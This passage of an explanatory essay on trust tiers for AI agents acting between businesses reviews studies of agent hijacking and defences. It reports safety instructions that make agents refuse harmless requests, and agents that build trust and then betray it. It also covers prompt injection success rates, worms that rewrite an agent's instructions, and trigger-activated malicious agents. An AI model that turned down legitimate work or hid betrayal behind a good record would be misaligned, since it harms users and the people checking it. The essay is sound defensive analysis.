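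When another assistant contradicted a trusted assistant's risky answer, the lead agent still acted on that answer in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0–100% across 16 combinations of model and software. When the lead agent could decide how many assistants to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

Mao and colleagues also tried proving to the lead agent that the labels were genuine, using one model, Minimax-M3, in three software set-ups. The harm score rose in all three. The largest rise was from 17.6 to 24.1, and the smallest was 0.2 points. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures of vulnerability, but it lowered the harm score in only one set-up.

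These assistants all worked for the same principal, so the experiment isn't a model of Ana and Ben. But it suggests that a valid signature could both fail to expose a hijacking and make the attacker's request more convincing, if the model treats proof of identity as a reason to believe the message's contents. Ana's agent needs to know who sent a bill in order to pay it, but the model could assess whether the request makes sense before it sees the sender's name.

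### Turning trust up

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied the level of trust between agents, setting it at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In each of 1,488 exchanges, one agent held sensitive information and another wanted something from it. In their standard example, a project manager needs the total cost of a team's salaries, and a list of names and salaries would reveal more than necessary. The 19 scenarios were set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a colony on Mars.

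Their over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the final output contains anything beyond the minimum the task needs:

over-exposure rate = exchanges that reveal too much ÷ all exchanges

Authorization drift measures how much this rate changes with trust. It is the variance of the rates at the three levels. If the rates are r₁, r₂ and r₃ and their mean is r̄, then, with equal weights:

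drift = [(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + (r₃ − r̄)²] ÷ 3

For DeepSeek, the rates were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, which gives a mean of 0.35 and a drift of 0.0268. A drift of zero means trust made no difference. The measure doesn't indicate direction, so a model that leaked less as trust rose could have the same drift as one that leaked more.

| Model and defence | Rate at trust 0.1 | Rate at 0.5 | Rate at 0.9 | Drift |
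|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, information split up | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian agent | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, information split up | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.0091 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian agent | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.0128 |

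Every model revealed more as trust rose, and Llama-3-8B changed most. Requests that were urgent or outside the agent's usual duties led to over-exposure in 41% of exchanges, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. An attacker using Ben's agent would therefore do better to invent a plausible emergency than to impersonate someone.

Xu and colleagues also report that trust made agents more successful at their tasks. For Llama-3-8B, they say success rose from 0.05 at low trust to 0.71 at high trust. But these are exactly the model's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots over-exposure, so while the gain in task success is plausible, these numbers aren't evidence for it.

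The definition of over-exposure is strict enough to count some sensible decisions as failures. In one scenario, a warehouse is on fire and its manager can't move the gold alone. Giving the door code to a trusted employee counts as over-exposure, though most people would probably do it. The over-exposure rate also depended on the software connecting the agents. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek's rate was 0.12 in one framework and 0.38 in another, about as large a difference as between the rates at trust levels 0.1 and 0.5. Each combination of scenario, trust level and system had only about four exchanges.

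The main limitation is that the experimenters set the level of trust with sentences stating that the agent did not trust the other party at all or trusted it "very much". Their design also called for looser controls on information as trust rose, so part of the result was built into the experiment. Agents may act differently when their trust comes from experience. Still, if Ana describes Ben as a trusted contact in her agent's instructions, the model may treat that description as permission to reveal information.

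#### What the defences achieved

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One split the sensitive information among several agents, so a seeker needed pieces from more than one. The other added a guardian agent that coached the holder of the information and checked its answers before they went out.

Both defences reduced over-exposure at high trust, by about half for Llama-3-8B and about a fifth for DeepSeek. Splitting the information reduced drift more, but partly by increasing over-exposure at low trust, where DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.12 to 0.21. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to the extra messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure. If the low-trust rate had stayed at 0.12, DeepSeek's drift would have fallen by 53% instead of the reported 79.5%. With either defence, more than a third of high-trust exchanges still revealed too much.

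#### Changing trust inside the model

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) intervened inside six open models instead of relying on a sentence about trust. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply relied on a user's claim that the model couldn't verify, while the other did the same job without relying on it. From these pairs they learned a direction, v, in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They replaced each activation h with h + αv as the model read users' messages and the output of tools. A positive α increased trust and a negative α reduced it.

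Reducing trust (α = −2) cut the success rate of prompt injection against Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. Raising trust made most of the models more likely to do harm, but had a smaller effect on injection. When the researchers reduced trust only in users' messages, the success rate of injections through tools did not fall, so caution towards one source doesn't automatically protect a model from attacks through another.

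More trust also made models more likely to leak confidential documents when an outsider asked for them, but not more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had requested. Trust seems mainly to affect whether a model does what others ask, which is the danger when a trusted contact is hijacked. The technique requires access to a model's internals, so Ana couldn't use it on most commercial models. Lasnier and colleagues also acknowledge that their direction may capture related traits, such as general doubt.

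### The price of suspicion

Making Ana's agent more suspicious could protect it, but could also lead it to turn down legitimate requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), presented at AAAI, a major AI conference, measured both effects. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. The researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion and counted how often the laboratory survived. In a separate experiment, they gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

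They tried two kinds of defence, a general safety instruction and what they call a vaccine, which is a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each came in a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading.

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
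| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions improved security but made the models much less cooperative. Under the active instruction, for example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o went from accepting 91.7% of the odd requests to 16.7%. The vaccines barely reduced cooperation, possibly because an example shows a model what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes anything unusual seem suspect.

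Neither kind of defence worked for every model. The active instruction reduced the laboratory's survival rate with GPT-3.5 Turbo from 86.1% to 66.7%. With GPT-4o mini, the laboratory blew up half the time with or without the passive vaccine. The study covered one laboratory, 12 attack messages and models that are now old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Still, the study shows that a test that counts only the attacks stopped can make a damaging defence look excellent.

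Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests Ana receives each week are unusual but legitimate. At the average rates in the study, an undefended agent would turn down about 6 of them, and an agent with the passive instruction would turn down about 24. One of those 24 might be a request from Ben's agent to move a delivery to a different address because a road is closed.

Newer research suggests the trade-off depends on whether a model can check a claim for itself. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes work by Hussain and Nielbo on 23 models, in which measures that helped models resist mistaken peers generally made them less open to correct ones. Letting models reason improved both resistance and openness on questions whose answers they could work out, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions. Ana's agent can recalculate the total on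 Ben's bill, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether he has changed banks.

Written warnings offer limited protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in the AgentWorm tests by Zhang and colleagues, even the most specific warning reduced the worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Few users seem to have tried such warnings. None of 393 publicly shared personality templates for agents protected the agent's core settings from changes requested by a peer.

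A moderate amount of distrust may be practical. With α at −1, Lasnier and colleagues found less harmful behaviour and only a slight loss on ordinary tasks for most models. At −2, the loss was larger, especially for the Olmo models. They suggest setting trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web content. A contact like Ben would still be a problem, because his agent's messages may contain text from the web.

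Before Ana settles Ben's tier, she can measure how much her own agent defers to him. She would set up a test copy with no access to real money or files, then send it identical requests under Ben's name and a stranger's, keeping its standing instructions the same. Some requests should be harmful, and others odd but legitimate. With 100 attempts under each name and a success rate near 50%, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. She would need to repeat the test whenever she changed the model or its instructions.

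## Deciding what each tier allows

A test like that shows Ana what her agent will do for Ben's agent when nothing stops it. She still has to decide what it may do, and designers of agent systems disagree about what that permission should depend on. Some base it on the relationship and apply fewer checks to a contact with a good record, while others base it on the request and don't relax the checks for a good record alone.

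### Permission that comes with the relationship

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes rules for agents that hand tasks to one another. It distinguishes reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each party sets for a particular kind of task. Together these produce what the paper calls graduated authority, in which a low-trust agent works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while a high-reputation agent works with minimal intervention.

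The paper is mostly about agents that receive tasks, whereas Ben's agent makes requests, but in both cases someone has to decide how much authority to give an agent based on its record. Three of the paper's arguments also apply to Ana.

Checking takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues argue that below a certain level of importance and risk, careful delegation takes more than the task is worth. If Ben's agent asks to move a proof from Tuesday to Wednesday, an elaborate check would be wasted.

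Some results are also very hard to verify, and they write that the choice is then between a highly trusted party and expensive supervision. Suppose Ben's agent reports that a paper is out of stock and recommends a similar one. Ana's agent can't easily confirm either statement, and three years of good advice from Ben may be the best evidence available.

Finally, a reputation is an asset that its owner can lose. If the standing of Ben's agent saves him time and brings him work, he has a reason to protect the agent from hijacking. This matters because Ana can't secure Ben's agent for him.

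Companies already offer such designs. Amazon Web Services describes one in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, which turns a score between 0 and 100 into four tiers. Agents in the lowest tier can only read and list. In the second tier they can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions. In the third they can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. In the top tier, for scores above 90, they have full access, and people review their actions only afterwards.

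AWS built this for a company's own agents, whose reasoning and logs the company can inspect, and reports no results from using it. The top tier would be dangerous if applied to contacts, because Ben's agent would probably qualify after three good years, and anyone who hijacked it would then have full access until somebody read the audit.

### Permission that standing can't earn

The opposing view is called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets it out for NIST, the US standards institute, and compares older network security to an airport. Passengers go through one checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Attackers who got past a company's checkpoint could likewise move between its systems with little hindrance. Security specialists were arguing against this arrangement by 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust"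 while at the research firm Forrester.

Zero trust moves access checks as close as possible to each resource. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource carries out the decision. The requester gets only the privileges needed for the task, and access to one resource doesn't bring access to another. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They apply the same zero trust principles to work with partner organisations.

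Ana's tier is like an airport boarding area, where everyone has already passed the checkpoint. Ben's agent was cleared three years ago, and an attacker who takes it over gains all the access the tier allows. Rose and colleagues also object to granting privileges by class, and recommend assigning them to each user or program individually instead of on the basis of role alone.

Zero trust still allows some trust. Rose and colleagues let a decision consider previously observed behaviour, and they accept that a requester's trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". A good record can therefore count in Ben's favour, but it can't justify a decision by itself.

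The approach also helps Ana less than it helps a large company. Many of its checks concern the state of the requester's computer, such as whether its software is up to date or shows signs of tampering. Ana can't run such checks on Ben's computer, and even a well-maintained computer can run a hijacked agent. Zero trust helps her mostly through its narrow permissions. It can also return her to her original problem, because a person has to decide any request that her rules don't settle.

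In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six possible grounds for trusting an agent: outside credentials, its own claims, cryptographic proof, money at stake, reputation, and limits on what it can do. They conclude that none is sufficient. For example, cryptographic proof can show that an agent carried out certain steps, but not that those steps were a good idea.

Putting money at stake is a weak deterrent to hijacking. Hu and Rong note that a bond does little to deter an attacker who is willing to lose it. A hijacker would be risking someone else's money. If Ben had posted a bond, it could compensate Ana, but it would give the attacker no reason to hold back.

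Hu and Rong's advice is to "start trustless, then relax". They would let an agent's reputation affect how often it may act and how many of its actions are reviewed, but never exempt it from a core safeguard. They assign their tiers, T0 to T3, to actions rather than agents. Reading public information is T0, and a small, reversible payment is T1. At T2, where the consequences are serious, each transaction needs fresh evidence or several independent approvals. T3 covers critical and life-critical work and adds human control.

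### A ceiling that requests must still fit under

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Tomašev and colleagues would give standing permission only for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they want permission granted at the moment of use, for that task only, and with human approval where appropriate. They cite the confused deputy problem as their reason. Rose and colleagues do let history influence a decision.

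Official advice is similar. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) told organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. By July, it was recommending that organisations increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, with people still approving high-impact actions.

A mixed design can use both kinds of permission. The tier limits what Ana's agent may do for Ben without asking her, and each request within that limit must also qualify on its own facts, even if the requester has a good record. For a bill, those facts might be that it matches an order and names an account Ana has confirmed.

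The table compares the results for four invented bills.

| Bill | Relationship alone | Request alone | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's agent bills $400 for a job Ana ordered, payable to his usual account | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Ben's agent bills $1,900 for no known job, payable to a new account | Pays | Asks Ana | Asks Ana |
| A new supplier's agent bills $400 for a job Ana ordered, payable to a confirmed account | Asks Ana | Pays | Asks Ana |
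| Ben's agent bills $6,000 for a job Ana ordered, payable to his usual account | Asks Ana | Pays | Asks Ana |

Checking the record guards against dishonest principals and error-prone agents, which Ana can't yet rule out with the new supplier, while checking the request can expose a hijacked agent. The drawback is that Ana's agent interrupts her to ask what to do whenever either test fails.

The evidence for the mixed design is mostly indirect. Tomašev and colleagues, like Hu and Rong, give reasons for their proposals but don't test them. The best experimental support comes from the four-agent chain described earlier, which favours checking each request. That experiment doesn't show how high a ceiling should be, which depends on what Ana has to lose.

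### From a list of actions to a set of limits

Setting limits is easier when you start with actions rather than people. Ana can list everything her agent can do for a contact, then ask whether she can undo each action, how much it could cost her, and what it would reveal.

Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending it as an example of an irreversible one. More actions are irreversible when they involve another organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or given it data, the agent's owner can't undo this alone. Ana would need Ben's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which are far slower than an agent.

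This makes reading riskier than it is among a company's own agents, where designs generally treat it as the safest permission and give it to the lowest tier. When Ben's agent reads one of Ana's files, the contents leave her business and she can't get them back, whereas a payment to the wrong place can at least sometimes be recovered.

Ana's list for Ben might look like this. The limits are assumptions, like the rest of the example.

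| Action | Can Ana undo it? | Possible cost | What it reveals | Ben's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a proof or delivery date | Usually | A late job | Her schedule | Allowed, with a weekly summary |
| Open the files for a current job | No | Small | Artwork | Allowed while the job is open |
| Book a job | Until printing starts | Up to $2,000 | Her plans | Provisional until Ana confirms it |
| Pay a bill | Only with help from Ben or a bank | Up to $2,000 a day | Little | Allowed up to that amount, if the bill qualifies |
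| Open the customer list | No | Hard to price | Names and addresses | Ana decides each time |
| Change bank details | Not once money has moved | Payments to every supplier | Little | No tier allows it |
| Change her agent's instructions, tools or limits | Only if she notices | Whatever her agent can reach | Whatever her agent can read | No tier allows it |

The last column contains two decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on what its tools let it do, from its autonomy, which is how much it works without its user. Ana can restrict agency by making the customer list unavailable to any request from Ben. She can restrict autonomy by keeping the list available but approving each use. The essay describes five roles for a user, from operator to observer, and Ana can choose a different one for each row. She is an observer for delivery dates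 and an approver for the customer list.

#### Limits for each contact and kind of action

Limits have to cover a period of time, not just single requests, because an attacker can divide a large theft into small ones. If Ana's only rule were that no bill may exceed $2,000, Ben's agent could send ten bills of $1,900 in a morning. File access needs the same kind of limit, since a contact that normally opens three files a week has no obvious reason to open 300.

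Limits should also differ between contacts in the same tier. Ben needs artwork and Ana's accountant needs her ledger, but neither needs both. Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that are narrower than a whole tool or dataset, such as the right to read only certain rows of a table. Ana can give a new contact the tier's permissions and then remove whatever that contact doesn't need.

Some actions are riskier together than apart. If Ben's agent can both book a job and bill for it, an attacker who controls it can create the order that Ana's agent will check the bill against. Companies have long dealt with this by separating duties, and Reid and colleagues recommend doing the same with agents, so that no agent can both initiate and approve an important action. That is why the table makes Ben's bookings provisional, while jobs that Ana orders herself need no further confirmation.

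Ana's agent also shouldn't enforce these limits itself, because the tests described earlier show how readily a model can produce reasons to make an exception. AWS puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides any rules that allow it. It also hides forbidden tools from the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try to call them.

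#### Trust that stops at the contact

Ben sends some of his binding work to another firm. His agent might ask Ana's agent to give the files directly to that firm's agent, on the grounds that the firm is working for Ben.

AWS handles such chains by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent involved. Tomašev and colleagues propose "privilege attenuation", under which an agent that delegates part of a task can pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Ana can adopt a stricter rule under which Ben's tier covers only Ben's agent. The binder starts as a stranger, and Ana approves its access to the files herself. She has to give one approval for each new subcontractor.

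A recommendation from Ben's agent shouldn't change this. For long chains, where nobody can monitor every agent directly, Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed reports. Ben's agent would monitor the binder's agent and report on its work, and Ana would rely on Ben's ability to supervise. That could work well for judging the quality of the binding, but it offers no protection if Ben's agent has been hijacked, because the attacker would then control the reports too.

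Even a strict rule covers only access that someone openly requests, so it doesn't cover planted text that Ben's agent passes on from the binder.

#### Actions that no tier unlocks

A few actions can do so much damage that an agent should always need approval for them, however good its record. Changing bank details is one, because it redirects later payments, even legitimate ones. Changing an agent's standing instructions or tools is another, because this is how the worm in the OpenClaw tests survived restarts and spread.

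The limits need the same protection. Microsoft's toolkit, described earlier, lets agents in its highest tier change the rules. That may suit a company's own administrative agent, but a hijacked contact with this power could first remove every other limit. For the same reason, no contact's agent should be able to add another contact or move one to a higher tier.

These rules should apply even to the oldest and best contacts. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. A hijacker can get the same result without the wait by taking over an agent whose owner has built up trust honestly.

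Ana can still do herself what the agent is forbidden to do. If Ben really has changed banks, she phones him on a number she already has and enters the new details.

### Tiers that sort agents by other things

Several published schemes also use the word "tier", but they classify different things, and a high tier in one is weak evidence of what a contact should be allowed to do.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how the agents are governed. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, either by agreement or because a platform imposes them. In open environments, no central body governs the agents, so each party starts from distrust and contains and verifies every interaction.

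By this classification, Ana and Ben are still in the open environment after three years of good business, though a written agreement about how their agents behave could move them out of it. The agreement might define terms such as "authorised", give each side time to cancel a large commitment, and set out how to settle disputes. These measures would make it easier for Ana to recover from a hijacking, but they wouldn't help her detect one.

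*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), written for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP, sorts agents into tiers by how well their identity has been established. Agents in Tier 1 have passed a cryptographic check, such as proving control of an internet domain, and are eligible to take part in financial transactions, chains of delegation and work with other organisations. In Tier 2, an organisation vouches for its agent without proof, and the agent can generally only look things up. Tier 3 is only for experiments.

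Hood's document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has neither adopted nor endorsed this draft, and Hood calls it an early working draft.

Ana can still use Hood's distinction between an agent's identity tier and its trust score, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects behaviour. Hood forbids treating them as the same thing. An agent can be in Tier 1 with a score of only 0.30. The draft also recommends fresher scores for riskier actions. A score can be up to 24 hours old for a read, but no more than 30 seconds old for a payment.

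The schemes differ in where they would place Ben's agent on the morning of its hijacking.

| Scheme | What determines the tier | Ben's hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Rules that bind both sides | Same tier as the day before |
| Hood | Strength of the identity check | Still Tier 1, if it had qualified |
| AWS | Recent performance | Same tier until something lowers its score |
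| Hu and Rong | Stakes of the action | No tier of its own; a large payment still needs fresh evidence |

Only Hu and Rong's scheme raises its requirements when the attacker asks for more. The others can help decide whether somebody belongs on Ana's contact list, but they can't replace limits on actions.

### Pricing Ben's tier

A calculation with assumed figures can show whether the limits are reasonable. If each of the 20 contacts' agents independently has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a given year, the chance that none is hijacked that year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance of at least one hijacking is therefore about 33% a year.

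Suppose also that it takes five days to stop a hijacked agent. With a cap of $2,000 a day, the attacker could take up to $10,000. The expected loss from Ben's agent is then:

yearly chance of a hijacking × daily cap × days to stop it = 0.02 × $2,000 × 5 = $200 a year

In return, Ana doesn't have to approve 2,600 requests a year from Ben's agent. If she spent two minutes checking each one properly, instead of the half-minute glance assumed earlier, that would save her about 87 hours. The tier costs her roughly $2.30 per hour saved.

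If the tier also let Ben's agent change the bank details in Ana's supplier list, that would affect payments to all 20 contacts. If each contact has the same cap as Ben, five days of diverted payments could reach 20 × $10,000, or $200,000. The expected loss would be $4,000 a year. If Ben changes banks once a year, Ana would save one two-minute approval a year.

The attacker could take the whole $200,000 only if every supplier were owed the full amount. But even a tenth of that would mean an expected loss of $400 a year to save those two minutes. The caps don't help either, because each diverted payment could be for a real job, at the right price, to a supplier Ana knows.

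#### Where the savings come from

The same reasoning shows a weakness in the original tier, which pays bills automatically. Suppose 2 of the 50 weekly requests from Ben's agent are bills. Approving them would take Ana about three and a half hours a year. The other 83 hours of savings come from requests about dates, proofs and files, which put almost no money at risk. Paying bills automatically therefore accounts for nearly all of the $200 expected loss but saves only three and a half hours, so each hour saved costs about $58. If Ana values her time at $30 an hour, she would do better to approve the bills herself, provided she reads them properly, which she probably would with only two a week.

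A tighter cap is another solution. The daily cap matched Ben's largest bill, so it allowed him to send that much every day. His two bills average $400 each, or $800 a week, so a limit of $2,000 in any seven days would rarely get in his way. It would reduce the most an attacker could take in five days from $10,000 to $2,000. The expected loss would fall to $40 a year, or about $12 for each hour saved on bills.

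Paying only into accounts that Ana has confirmed would reduce the loss further. Money paid on a false bill would then go to Ben, who could return it unless the attacker also controlled his bank account.

These calculations leave out losses Ana can't easily put a monetary value on. If her customer list leaked, she might lose nothing or lose her best client, so multiplying her estimate of the loss by 2% still gives only a guess. When the risk is disclosure, limiting what each contact can open is more useful than estimating an expected loss.

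#### When contacts fail together

The 33% figure depends on the hijackings being independent, and they probably aren't. Reid and colleagues expect organisations that deal with each other to use many of the same commercial models, often without knowing it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among agents makes them more likely to fail at the same time.

In the extreme case, all 20 contacts use the same model and an attack catches either all of them or none. The chance of any hijacking in a year drops from 33% to 2%. But if an attack succeeds, Ana faces 20 hijacked agents at once, and under the original daily caps they could take $200,000 in five days. If the contacts were independent, the chance of even three hijackings in a year would be below 1%.

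The expected loss across all 20 contacts is $4,000 a year in both cases. But Ana's business could probably survive losing $10,000 every few years, and perhaps could not survive losing $200,000 once.

Shared models only make losses happen together, but contacts who deal with each other can also raise the average loss, because one hijacking can cause another. Suppose five of Ana's contacts also work with Ben, and his hijacked agent has a 10% chance of infecting each of theirs. On average, his agent infects 0.5 others, which raises Ana's expected loss from an attack that starts with Ben from $10,000 to $15,000, before counting any further spread.

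Ana can ask her contacts which models they use, though they may not know or may not want to tell her. A limit across the whole tier doesn't depend on their answers. Even with the weekly cap of $2,000 each, 20 hijacked contacts could take $40,000 in five days. A shared limit of $20,000 in any seven days would halve that and still leave room for her normal payments, which come to $16,000 a week if everyone bills as Ben does. Once payments reached the limit, her agent would have to ask her about every further bill, including those from contacts whose agents were working properly.

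## Moving a contact up or down on its record

Ana bases Ben's limits on what she could lose, and they stay the same however his agent behaves. The Microsoft and AWS designs described earlier instead move an agent between tiers as its score changes. Score-based movement works reasonably well for contacts that make mistakes but badly for hijacked ones.

### From a record to a score

The simplest score keeps two running totals for each contact, a for good outcomes and b for bad ones:

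score = a ÷ (a + b)

Both totals usually start at 1, so a new contact scores 0.5. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, add a forgetting factor g, which shrinks old evidence, and a penalty w, which makes a failure count for more than a success. After each request, the totals change as follows:

- After a success, a becomes g × a + 1 and b becomes g × b.
- After a failure, a becomes g × a and b becomes g × b + w.

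If a contact succeeds with a constant probability r, its score settles down. The total a levels off at r ÷ (1 − g), where the amount forgotten each time equals the average gain. In the same way, b levels off at w(1 − r) ÷ (1 − g). The term 1 − g cancels, which leaves the steady-state score:

T* = r ÷ (r + w(1 − r))

With a penalty of 3, a contact that succeeds nine times in ten settles at a score of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one that succeeds three times in ten settles at about 0.13. The forgetting factor affects how quickly a score settles, but not its final value. Ana has to allow for the penalty when she chooses a threshold. At this penalty, a contact must succeed about 92% of the time to reach a threshold of 0.8.

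Suppose Ana uses those two values, and Ben's agent starts with a and b both at 1 and makes 50 clean requests. Without forgetting, a is now 51, b is still 1, and the score is 0.98. Three failures in a row lower the score to 0.84, and a fourth lowers it to just below 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a is close to 10 and b is almost zero after the 50 requests, so a single failure lowers the score to 0.75.

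| Forgetting factor | Failures in a row needed after 50 clean requests | Failures in a row needed after three clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 4 | 650 |
| 0.985 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Some forgetting is necessary. Ben's agent has made 7,800 requests in three years, and if none of them were forgotten, it could fail every request for 13 weeks before losing its tier.

Too much forgetting causes different problems. At 0.9, the score reflects roughly the last ten requests, or one working day for Ben's agent. If 2% of legitimate requests fail, Ana's 20 contacts produce 20 failures a week. Each failure would put a contact below 0.8 for its next three requests, so Ana would have to handle about 60 extra requests a week. An attacker whose false bill failed could also restore Ben's score with three harmless messages about delivery dates.

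*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, applies forgetting while an agent is inactive. Both totals shrink at the same rate, so the score stays the same but rests on less evidence. If Ben's agent were silent long enough to halve its totals of 51 and 1, two failures would demote it instead of four. Johnson also requires a minimum number of interactions before an agent can leave the lowest tier. Ana needs a similar rule, because a new contact that starts at 1-1 reaches 0.8 after only three clean requests.

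### How a hijacked contact keeps its score

Ben's score depends on what Ana's agent records. When the agent pays the false bill for $1,900 and logs a completed payment, *a* goes up by 1. Ben's score stays high or rises until somebody discovers the fraud.

Catching the fraud immediately may not be enough either. Suppose the attacker sends two false bills among 50 requests each week and Ana's agent rejects both. Ben's agent still has a reliability of 96%, which gives a steady-state score of 0.89. An honest agent that gets two delivery dates wrong each week would have the same score.

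*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving more weight to outcomes on critical tasks, so a false bill could count for more than a wrong date. It targets agents that earn trust in order to betray it, as in the "last-mile betrayal" described earlier. Such an agent could register as a new supplier, do a few months of decent work and wait for a higher tier, without needing to hijack Ben's agent.

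Their experiments offer some of the better evidence that records help. In teams of agents that wrote code, some members worked normally until a trigger made them malicious. A quick check passed suspicious instructions to a jury of other agents, and votes from agents with good scores counted for more. The system blocked 92.4% of attacks on average. Without the evolving scores, the blocking rate was about 5 to 21 percentage points lower.

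A stricter rule that isolated an agent after a single failed check blocked slightly more attacks (94.8%). But it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2% for the scoring system, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%. Language models normally make occasional errors, so a score that tolerates one is valuable.

That tolerance also gives a patient attacker time. In a 100-turn case study, Li and colleagues had an agent mix attacks with good work. Its score first dropped sharply at turn 7, recovered somewhat, and didn't fall far enough for the agent to be isolated until turn 69. Ben's agent would take nearly a week and a half to make that many requests.

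The score fell only because the checks recognised the attacks. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls the patient attacker's strategy "trust camouflage" and argues that records will expose such an agent once it deviates. This argument has the same weakness, since something must first identify the malicious message.

A low score is therefore a good reason to move a contact down, but a high score is a weaker reason to move one up. Ana can let the system demote contacts automatically but decide on promotions herself.

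### Capping the score when one part fails

Nipu and colleagues try to stop an agent from hiding a serious failure behind good behaviour. They give it five scores instead of one, for the reliability of its claims, its cooperation, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with governance. A low score on a prerequisite reduces the scores that depend on it:

effective score = own score × [1 − c × (1 − prerequisite's score)]

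Here c, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dependence. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for cooperation but only 0.2 for the reliability of its claims. Its effective score for cooperation is 0.18 if c is 1, and 0.54 if c is 0.5. With several prerequisites, the score is multiplied by a reduction factor for each one.

The system then combines the five effective scores into a composite, an average that leans heavily towards the lowest score. With equal weights and the exponent of −6 that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation, the composite can't be more than about 1.31 times the lowest score. If the reliability of an agent's claims falls to 30%, its reliability score settles at about 0.13 and the composite can't settle above 0.16, however cooperative the agent is. The system recalculates the composite at every step, and the agent keeps a permission only while both the composite and the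 required individual scores are high enough.

The evidence for this design is a numerical study without live language models, in which a program generated successes and failures at chosen rates. After 80 steps, the program cut the reliability of the agent's claims from about 0.9 to 0.30 and left cooperation at 0.93. Over 400 runs, the agent lost its high-risk permission 3.1 steps later on average. The simulated scores matched the steady-state formula to within 0.007. These results confirm that the mathematics works as intended, but they don't show how the system would perform with real agents.

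The quick response also suggests that an honest agent might lose its permission after failing a couple of checks by chance. With the simulation's settings, two failed checks lower a score of 0.75 only to about 0.68. If that small drop pushed the composite below the threshold of 0.55, the composite must have been close to the threshold while the agent was still reliable. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents would lose permission this way.

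#### Would any check fail?

The design assumes that every part of the score has a check that a compromised agent fails more often than an honest one. The simulation guarantees this, because the failing part fails 70% of its checks.

Ben's hijacked agent might pass all of them. It could still answer factual questions correctly, cooperate politely and keep complete, properly signed logs, and sending bills is part of its role. Nipu and colleagues simulate an agent that confidently makes false statements in general, but the attacker needs Ben's agent to make only one false statement, about where to send the money.

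This assumption matters because, in the steady-state formula, an agent's score depends on how often it passes checks. If honest agents pass a check 95% of the time and hijacked ones 90%, their scores settle at 0.86 and 0.75, and a threshold between the two will eventually separate them. If hijacked agents also pass 95% of the time, both groups settle at 0.86 and no threshold can separate them.

Ana has one informative check, the test that her mixed design already applies to every bill, but it stops the false $1,900 payment whatever Ben's score is. With the cap, a failed bill can also close Ben's access to her files, which a limit on payments alone would leave open.

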